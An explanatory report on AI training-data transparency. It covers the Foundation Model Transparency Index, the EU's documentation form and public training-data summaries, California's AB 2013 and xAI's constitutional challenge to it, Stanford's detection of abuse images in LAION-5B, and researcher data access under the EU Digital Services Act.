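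For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 34 questions about the resources behind each company's main model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

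IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Training data was among the weakest areas, with eight of the 13 companies earning no points for the data's size, languages, subjects, accessibility or reproducibility.

The fall of 17 points probably overstates the decline. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the mix of companies changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report. In 2025 only some did, and they scored about twice as high as the rest. Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had once published. AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer names its computing provider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also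 reports a decline in transparency, but it probably relies on the same scores.

None of this shows how well the EU's rules work. The Index measures what companies tell the public, but most Annex XI information goes only to officials. The researchers also finished scoring before the EU could fine anyone. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, helped write the Code's transparency chapter, so he has a stake in both.

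### How documentation fails

Blankvoort and colleagues propose six qualities for judging the EU's public summaries of training data: clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension. The same qualities apply to technical documentation, and most bad entries lack at least one of them.

Missing entries are the easiest problem to find with a list of required fields, though some responses fill a field without providing the required information. Anthropic, for example, responded to 27 of the Index's 100 questions with the same statement that the information was proprietary. The EU Form handles one kind of gap well. If a provider can't estimate its energy use because a supplier withholds data, it must state what information it lacks, so the regulator knows what to ask the supplier for.

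One way to spot a vague entry is to check whether it would also be true of a competitor's model. Earlier editions of the Index gave a point for describing a language model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 edition gives the point only for a list of abilities that the developer specifically trained the model to have.

Comparing dates can reveal outdated documentation. The Form carries a version number and the date of its last update, and all 13 companies in the 2025 Index publish a log of changes to their models. If Larkmoor's log shows a new version in June but its documentation dates from March, someone should ask the company why it hasn't updated the documentation.

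Simple arithmetic can catch text copied from another model's file. Suppose Larkmoor's form lists 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The usual formula gives only 6.3 × 10^24 operations for that many parameters and tokens. The compute figure probably belongs to Larkmoor's 400-billion-parameter model, unless Larkmoor trained on the data almost six times over, which its description of the training process should mention. The AI Office could notice the mismatch, but a national authority would probably miss it because it would have only a range for the parameters and an order of magnitude for the compute.

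Entries can also be accurate but uninformative. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted. In 2025 it instead wrote that its computing providers had sustainability and carbon offset programmes. Readers cannot use that statement to compare models or estimate electricity costs.

### Turning a vague entry into a checkable one

The Form asks providers how they detect unsuitable data, including personal data that they may not lawfully process. Larkmoor might write:

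> Larkmoor uses industry-standard filters to remove personal information from its training data.

A checkable version, with invented figures, would read:

> In March 2026 Larkmoor ran version 2.1 of its name filter on all 48 million customer chats and deleted 1.3 million of them. Staff then read a random sample of 2,000 remaining chats and found patients' names in 14. Larkmoor did not run the filter on the web crawl. It has kept the filter, the logs and the sample.

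The second version reflects far worse on Larkmoor. If 14 chats in 2,000 contain a patient's name, about 330,000 of the remaining chats probably do. The second version also states that nobody filtered the web crawl, which a reader couldn't tell from the first. An inspector with access to the data could rerun the filter and read another 2,000 chats. If 200 of them contained names, Larkmoor would have to explain why it had reported a much lower rate.

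### Is documentation just box-ticking?

Critics say that companies will produce paperwork nobody reads and carry on as before. Longpre and colleagues favour documentation, but they described much of what existed for datasets as terse and "performative".

Precise questions sometimes get information out of companies. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to secure their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about this. When a partly different group of 13 developers were asked about it for the 2025 Index, eight disclosed their measures, some for the first time. Rules can also influence which risks companies consider. Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code names as a systemic risk, and Wan and colleagues see this as a sign of the Code's influence.

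Business customers also seem to value documentation. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high in the Index as those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know about its data and how it was tested. IBM advertises its openness.

Writing the documentation looks like a modest amount of work for a company that can train a large model. The seven companies that wrote their own Index reports answered 100 questions in four to six weeks, and the EU Form is shorter. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do so.

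The critics are largely right about SB 53's basic report for smaller frontier developers, which contains little more than a product page. Their criticism applies less to the EU Form's exact figures, because a competent official can compare them with one another and with the developer's records. But there is no evidence yet that documentation has made any model safer, and outsiders can't judge the confidential files. Under the Code, Larkmoor would send its figures to the AI Office only if the office asked for them, so a badly completed form could go unread for ten years.

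## Requiring a public summary of training data

A public summary of training data is harder to ignore than a confidential form, because anyone can read it. The most likely readers have a stake in the data. A newspaper may want to know whether a model was trained on its articles, a privacy regulator may ask whether a company used private messages, and a safety researcher may check whether the data included instructions for making a nerve agent.

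The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the market, including providers of open-source models, whom the AI Act exempts from some other duties. All providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

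### The EU template

The template has three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself, the model, and any earlier model it modified. It then ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the latest month in which it collected data.

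These bands are so wide that Larkmoor, with 15 trillion tokens, would tick the same box as a rival with 100 trillion. The middle band for text covers a 10,000-fold range. The AI Office can get the amount of data to two significant figures from the confidential documentation.

The second section covers where the data came from, and the level of detail depends on the source:

- **Public datasets**, meaning free collections that anyone can download. The provider must name and link to the large ones and describe the rest in general terms.
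- **Licensed data.** The provider states whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and for which types of content. It doesn't have to name the rightsholders.
- **Other private datasets**, such as those from data brokers. The provider names them only if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise describes them.
- **Crawled data**, which the provider's own software collected from websites. The provider names its crawlers, describes how they behave at paywalls and similar barriers, gives the dates and kinds of site, and lists the main domains.
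- **User data.** The provider states whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- **Synthetic data**, which other AI models generated. The provider names those models if they are on the market.
- **Anything else**, such as digitised paper archives or examples written by hired experts.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model. For a big model, that threshold is high. If Larkmoor drew 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, it would have to name only those above 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 books, at 100,000 words each, comes to about 27 billion tokens, so Larkmoor could train on all of it without naming it.

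The rule on crawled domains is more demanding. A provider must rank the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, then list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Larkmoor crawled 2 million domains, it would list 1,000 as a small firm and 200,000 as a large one. Ranking by volume favours big publishers, so a national newspaper would probably be listed, while an illustrator with forty pictures on her own site would not. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain.

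The third section covers only two aspects of how the provider processed the data. The provider describes in general terms how it respected opt-outs, which EU copyright law lets rightsholders use to exclude their works from text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. It can keep the details of its methods secret.

A summary must cover every stage of training, including the later stages that shape a model's tone and what it refuses to do. It doesn't have to cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them. If a provider trains a model further on data that would change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

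### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 gives developers a list of topics but no form to fill in, so they choose the length and layout. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the twelve topics, most of which overlap only partly with the EU template.

| AB 2013 topic | Nearest part of the EU template |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and top crawled domains, but not of licensors |
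| How the data serves the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, in ranges if need be | One of three size bands |
| Kinds of data | Types of content |
| Whether the data includes protected works or is all in the public domain | No direct question, only how the provider respected opt-outs |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Yes or no, with the type of content |
| Whether the data includes personal information | No direct question, but two on user data |
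| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it | Opt-outs and illegal content only |
| When the developer collected it, and whether collection continues | Crawling dates and latest collection date |
| When the developer first used it | None |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, with the names of the models that made it |

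California asks more directly than the EU about copyright and personal information. A developer must state whether its data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whereas an EU provider can describe its opt-out policy at length without admitting that it used any protected work. The EU template gets more detail about web sources, since AB 2013 does not expressly require a list of sites.

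AB 2013 also covers many more developers than the state's SB 53. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 2022, whether free or paid, and has no minimum size and no general exemption for open weights. It exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. Larkmoor would have to comply, as would a student who substantially modified someone else's model and put the result online.

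Because California doesn't prescribe a form, developers can more easily disclose very little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's Californian disclosure covers all its systems together and sorts their data into a few broad groups, such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data. The EU template at least requires OpenAI to answer for each model separately, unless the answers would be identical.

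### What two summaries give their readers

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September, the day before the model's EU release. OpenAI ticked the top band for text, images, audio and video. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but did not say which of the archive's many dated versions it used. The template offers yes and no boxes for commercial licences. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and explained that it enters "broad partnerships" that may include access to private archives.

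For crawled domains, OpenAI listed only categories of site, namely technical repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals. Its summary contains no domain names. This does not meet the field's requirements, although a company might defend it by citing the phrase "summarised narrative form" in the Commission's notice. The field requires the top 10% of domains, gives "example.com" as the pattern, and suggests a downloadable file if the list is long.

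Blankvoort and colleagues presented the summary for Apertus, a family of open language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, as an example for others to follow. The project filled in every field, marked the ones that didn't apply, and received full marks for the part on public datasets, where the template requires names and links. The reviewers' only criticism of the contents was that some answers included irrelevant material. They rated the usefulness of the sections on crawled and user data as not applicable, which suggests that the project did no crawling of its own and used no customers' data.

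Suppose a local newspaper reads both. OpenAI's summary gives the name of the company's crawler, GPTBot, so the newspaper can look for it in its server logs and block it from now on. But the newspaper can't learn whether its articles are already in the model. It might find them in Common Crawl, but OpenAI filtered that archive and didn't identify the version it used. With Apertus, the newspaper could download the named datasets and search them for its web address. This takes storage and some skill, and a match would still not prove that the articles survived the project's own filtering, but it would be enough reason to consult a lawyer.

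A privacy regulator would get more from OpenAI's summary, but mainly questions to ask. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model, probably because nobody had yet used GPT-6 Astra itself. It answered "yes" for its other products, ChatGPT and Codex. A ChatGPT user who stopped reading at the "no" would get the wrong idea. The summary also states that OpenAI "may use" these conversations, subject to opt-outs, which leaves open whether it did. The regulator would next ask how many conversations were included and how well the filter for personal information works. For Apertus, it could skip the questions about customer data and search the datasets for names and addresses.

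The crawling period in OpenAI's summary, roughly March 2013 to May 2026, is also questionable. The company was founded only in 2015, and in its Californian disclosure it dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. OpenAI may have included older pages that someone else had crawled, but under the template those would normally be listed as public datasets.

According to its summary, OpenAI collected some data as late as August 2026, so a safety researcher would know that any test published before then may have leaked into training. The summary also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. If she knows of a fault in one of them, she could check whether GPT-6 Astra has inherited it. With Apertus, she could search the training datasets directly for the test questions.

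Neither the EU's summary nor California's has to reveal whether a developer removed dangerous data, which may be what matters most to a reader. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. The EU template's question about removal covers only illegal content, so a developer wouldn't have to mention removing virology papers, which are legal. California's question about cleaning comes closer, but a developer could answer it by saying only that it deleted duplicates.

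### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has graded most of the EU summaries it could find. Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, called metrics. For example, one metric covers whether the provider gave its name and another whether it gave its contact details. The metrics include 54 on general information, 46 on crawled data, 14 on user data, and 30 on the document as a whole, including how easy it is to find. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0, then multiplies the score by a weight, which is higher for the important questions about sources. The results count towards one score for transparency and another for usefulness, each with a letter grade from A+ to F.

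In January 2026 the researchers found only four summaries, for Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish model Bielik and Bria AI's image model. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a summary. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

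The large companies published their summaries as the start of enforcement on 2 August approached. Five days after that date, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler, so site owners cannot block it. Some summaries took long searches to find.

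By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. These are a selection from the full list in its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
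| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Small open projects have the highest grades in the table, but publishing weights doesn't guarantee a good summary, as DeepSeek's grades show. The projects that do well tend to use data that is itself public, so they have little to hide and can simply link to the data.

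The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary and had none. Fourteen are Google's, and four are IBM's Granite models, even though IBM topped the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls the list preliminary. Some of the models may not need their own summary, because one summary can cover several versions with identical answers. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

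A low grade doesn't mean a company broke the law, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. If a quarter of the marks in a section came from optional fields, a company that answered only the required questions, all perfectly, would get 75%. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in seven of the ten fields that its summary labels optional, so it probably lost marks under this rule. But it would have lost marks under any fair scheme for the missing domains, which are mandatory.

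The researchers also skip questions that don't apply, which helps developers with simple data. A project that crawled nothing, for example, faces few of the 46 checks on crawling. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost nothing, and got an A for usefulness. That grade is reasonable for the document, but it is a misleading measure of how much the public knows.

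The arithmetic is also a little uncertain. According to the published method, a model's overall score is the average of its section scores. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, but the paper reports 86%. Either the paper omits some further weighting or it contains a mistake. The gap between Apertus and GPT-6 Astra is too wide for this to matter, but it could affect whether a model gets a C or a C+.

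### xAI's three claims

In California, the main dispute is over whether the state may require a summary at all. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued at the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. xAI made three constitutional claims in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and asked the court to block enforcement of the law while the case continues.

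One of xAI's arguments is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this can include trade secrets. xAI counts the sources of its data, the amounts, and its cleaning methods among its secrets. It gives the example of a legal AI model, for which every developer would think of using the courts' websites, but a developer that also found a less obvious archive would have an advantage until its rivals read about it. The company adds that it began building models in 2023, before the bill was introduced, and had no reason to expect that a law would reach back to 2022.

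xAI's second claim is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment protects the choice of what not to say, including plain facts. xAI also argues that the law favours certain viewpoints, because it exempts security and defence systems and because a legislative analysis of the bill mentioned bias in AI. The company says that consumers learn nothing useful from a list of datasets, that they care how a model performs, which xAI already reports, and that only competitors have the expertise to exploit the dataset information.

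Third, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and a developer can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be "100 words or 100 pages". The law also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which could include much more data.

The vagueness claim is a fair criticism of the drafting, which a legislature could have fixed with a form like the EU template. But it weakens the property claim, because if nobody knows how much detail the law demands, nobody can be sure that it demands a secret. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general disclosures, apparently without difficulty. If the state accepts those, xAI would have to explain why its own would be more damaging. xAI had itself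 posted a short disclosure as a precaution, but it argues that the state might reject this and demand more.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also rejected the viewpoint argument, because the remark about bias came from a supporter's testimony and the law doesn't require disclosures about bias. Sokhansanj and Arnold report in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that he still saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI winning its free speech claim later, once the court has more evidence.

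### Three standards of review

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Much of the argument there is about how suspicious a court should be when a law makes a company publish facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three standards.

Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test. Intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal used, applies to commercial speech. It requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient standard is named after *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

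Courts used to apply the lenient standard to most business disclosures but have become less willing to do so. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices about abortion services. The Ninth Circuit has since blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and another that made online services report on risks to children. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. In 2019, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones.

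California's attorney general calls the training data summaries "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares them to ingredient labels. It argues that parents want to know whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain child pornography, and that financial advisers want to know whether a tool is too opaque to use responsibly. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about products. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI replies that the state offered the lower court nothing beyond "consumer curiosity" and that the judge agreed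 this wasn't enough.

The law's purpose is similar to that of an ingredient label, but the results can be less specific. OpenAI's answer on domains is closer to a food label that lists only "grains, oils and flavourings". xAI could fairly question how useful such a summary is to the public. The usual remedy would be to provide more detail, but that would also strengthen xAI's claim to have lost a secret.

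If strict scrutiny applied, AB 2013 would probably fall, and Transformer reports that the law's defenders fear nearly any disclosure law, about AI or not, would then be open to attack. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state could still win, but it would need evidence that each disclosure it requires serves a purpose, and companies could win temporary injunctions while judges weighed that evidence. Under the lenient standard, AB 2013 would be fairly safe.

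It would not necessarily protect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts, such as when they collected their data. Those three laws also make large developers assess catastrophic risk, and the Ninth Circuit blocked the child safety law because it required companies to give opinions on risk. In the three laws' favour, the court has suggested that a state can make companies publish policies they already have, and a safety framework is partly such a policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie each disclosure to the product that people use. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage elsewhere, according to Transformer.

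The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and AB 2013 remains in force. A decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The full case is on hold in the lower court.

### Protecting trade secrets

AB 2013 has no provision for withholding secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj considers a safety valve against claims like xAI's, though it reduces transparency somewhat. The EU avoids redaction by limiting what providers must disclose. The European Commission explains that its template requires little information about licensed data because rightsholders already know about their own contracts, and more about public datasets because they were never secret.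 Providers don't have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

This spares officials from ruling on thousands of claims of secrecy, but it also leaves out information that isn't secret. Larkmoor would tick "yes" and "text" for its medical journals. The publisher knows about the deal, but the doctors who wrote the articles may not, and they couldn't learn of it from the summary. The EU is also more lenient about older models. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, and they may leave gaps if they explain why they can't fill them. Similar allowances would resolve much of xAI's complaint about a law that reaches back to 2022.

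Most of what xAI wants to keep secret in California would also stay secret under the EU template, which requires amounts only in wide bands and little detail about data cleaning. The exception is the list of domains, which is more revealing than anything AB 2013 expressly requires. xAI has published EU summaries for two of its Grok models, and the lab gave each a C or C+ for transparency. xAI's fear about rivals remains untested, because the lab found no provider that listed its crawled sites when it reviewed the first 39 summaries.

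A legislature could avoid this problem by making the Commission's voluntary request system compulsory. A website's owner would prove that she controls the site, and the developer would have to tell her whether it had trained on her pages. The illustrator with forty pictures would then get an answer, which the top-10% list would never give her. Because only a site's owner could ask, a competitor couldn't reconstruct the whole list by asking about every site on the web.

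## Giving researchers controlled access to training data

A public summary can name a dataset without describing what is wrong with it. By 2023 it was widely known that the image model Stable Diffusion had been trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned pictures on the web compiled by the German non-profit LAION. People who worked with the list had seen hints that some of the pictures were child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the first systematic search.

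### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not look through the pictures because the law doesn't let researchers go looking for such images. But he could search LAION-5B without viewing any pictures, since it contained only their web addresses, captions and some calculated values. These values included a score for how likely each picture was to be explicit and a string of numbers representing what it showed.

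In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel says the work began when an outsider brought Stanford a sample of suspicious links. His team ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and got no matches. The team then found matches among the links that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be explicit. PhotoDNA fetched each picture itself, so Stanford didn't have to download it. The team sent the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could view the pictures and remove false matches.

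The team then searched for entries with numbers similar to those of each confirmed image. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar entries. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88. The team also used software from the child safety group Thorn to find abuse images that nobody had catalogued. Finally, it compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers never viewed any abuse images.

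404 Media reported the total as 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset at once.

The true number is still in dispute. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead, and his gut feeling was that the real total was two to five times what he had found. LAION (2024) compared its records with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection groups, found 2,236 matches, and called this an upper bound. But the bound covers only images that those groups already knew about, in exactly the form they had catalogued, because changing a single pixel changes the kind of fingerprint LAION used. LAION's figure therefore doesn't rule out Thiel's guess.

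### What a random sample would have found

Suppose an inspector had instead drawn 4,000 entries at random from the 5.85 billion. If the dataset contained 3,226 abuse images, each entry had about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of being one. The chance that all 4,000 entries would be harmless is

(1 − 3,226 ÷ 5,850,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.998

or 99.8%. With five times as many abuse images, Thiel's highest guess, it would still be 98.9%. For a 95% chance of finding even one of the 3,226, the inspector would have to check about 5.4 million entries. That would take almost two weeks at PhotoDNA's default limit of five a second, and checking the whole dataset would take 37 years.

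Finding no abuse images in a sample of 4,000 would also prove very little, because at 95% confidence the dataset could still contain as many as 4.4 million. Thiel's search for similar entries was far more effective. Of the live pictures it found, 4.5% were matches, roughly 80,000 times the rate in the dataset as a whole.

Random samples work well for finding common faults. In Larkmoor's sample of 2,000 chats, 14 contained a patient's name, and a sample of that size would almost always include a fault that frequent. To find something rare, a researcher has to search, look at the results and search again.

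### Searching text

Text is easier to search than pictures. Infini-gram, a search engine that researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 released in 2024, counts how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens, usually in a fraction of a second. It uses an index, built in advance, that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. In 2025, its developers used a more compact version to search web crawls and found many of the questions used to test language models, including up to 40% of those they checked from the reading test SQuAD.

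Ai2's OLMoTrace, also from 2025, highlights phrases in an Olmo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data and links to the documents they appear in. If the model gives a wrong date, a user can check whether a training document contains the same mistake. OLMoTrace misses paraphrases and translations, and a match doesn't prove that the model got the phrase from that document.

All these tools require access to the training data, as did Thiel's search. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Outsiders can try to infer what a closed model was trained on from its behaviour, but this is much less reliable than examining the data.

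### Six levels of access

Of the several ways to let people examine a dataset, publishing it gives the most access. The storage figures below are for Larkmoor's 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token.

| Level of access | What researchers can learn | What can leak | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published corpus | Anything, and others can repeat the work | Everything, permanently | Little for researchers, but possible lawsuits for the developer |
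| Search tool | Whether and how often a phrase occurs | Short passages, which a patient user could piece together | About 105 terabytes for an infini-gram index |
| Queries the developer runs | Answers to questions they thought of in advance | Only the answers | Developer's staff time for every query |
| Secure remote environment | Nearly anything, including answers to follow-up questions | Whatever someone memorises or photographs from the screen | Servers, and staff to check what leaves |
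| Supervised room | Much the same, but more slowly | Whatever someone memorises | Travel, a room and a supervisor for weeks |
| Copy held by a regulator | Anything, without the developer watching | Everything, if someone breaks in | About 60 terabytes of storage, and strong security |

Thiel's investigation would hardly have been possible if LAION had run the queries for him. He chose each round of searches based on the results of the previous one, and a developer has little reason to respond quickly when the results may embarrass it. Access to a caption search wouldn't have been enough either, because people who post abuse images don't label them honestly.

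Giving the regulator a copy prevents the developer from altering the data after learning what researchers are looking for. Storage is cheap, since 60 terabytes fits on a few large hard drives. Security is the main expense, particularly if one regulator stores ten developers' data in one place.

A law can let an official choose the level of access for each project, according to how sensitive the data is, rather than set one level for everyone. The EU already does this for social media.

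### Article 40 as a working model

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before that, researchers depended on the companies' goodwill. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter (now X) ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later.

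Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read. Article 40(4) is more ambitious and covers data that companies keep private, such as which posts each user saw or the results of tests on new features. The research must help people understand or reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for accessing the non-public data.

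The researcher applies through an EU website. She must show that she belongs to a research organisation, declare that she has no commercial interest in the project, disclose her funding, and promise to publish the results free of charge. She also describes the data she wants, explains why the project needs it, and says how she will protect it. Each company has to publish a catalogue of its data to help her, but she can request data that isn't listed.

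**Vetting.** Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator for this law. The researcher may apply through her own country's coordinator, which gives an opinion, but the coordinator where the company has its EU base decides. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days, or about four months, and can take longer if it explains why.

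If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets when access starts, when it ends and what form it takes. The company can suggest a form but can't choose it. The coordinator also publishes an overview so other researchers can see what is possible.

**Objection.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can argue only that it doesn't have the data or that access would create serious risks to its security or to confidential information, such as trade secrets. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but aren't an automatic reason to refuse. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. A company that still disagrees can request and pay for mediation, which can last up to 40 working days. The coordinator can decline to take part and isn't bound by the outcome. If every stage took its maximum time, the researcher would wait almost eight months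 after applying, not counting any court case.

For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure environment, where the researcher analyses the data without taking it away. Its operator must give each user a personal login, limit users to the approved data, keep logs, and provide enough computing power for the project. Otherwise, a company could ruin a study by offering a very slow machine. The company also cannot restrict which software the researcher uses unless the request allows it.

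The researcher publishes her findings, but the data stays where it is, so other scientists can't easily check her work. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that the regulator can withdraw access at any time.

### The first year of Article 40

The procedure for requesting non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). That headline was premature, as the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and described them as still under assessment. The coordinators had not approved any applications by mid-September, almost eleven months after the start, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes from a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social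 science institute.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch announced only that it was requesting the data, which fits Weller's account better.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data was rejected. They and a colleague applied on the day the website opened, seeking data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission was already investigating. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven points.

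One of the five was proof that they were researchers. They worked full time at two Dutch universities, but the documents they sent were not in English or Irish, the only languages that Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* accepts. They had also written too little about their independence, their security, the data they needed and for what period, and what they would publish. They now advise applicants to treat the application as a legal proceeding instead of a grant proposal, and to involve the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the first day.

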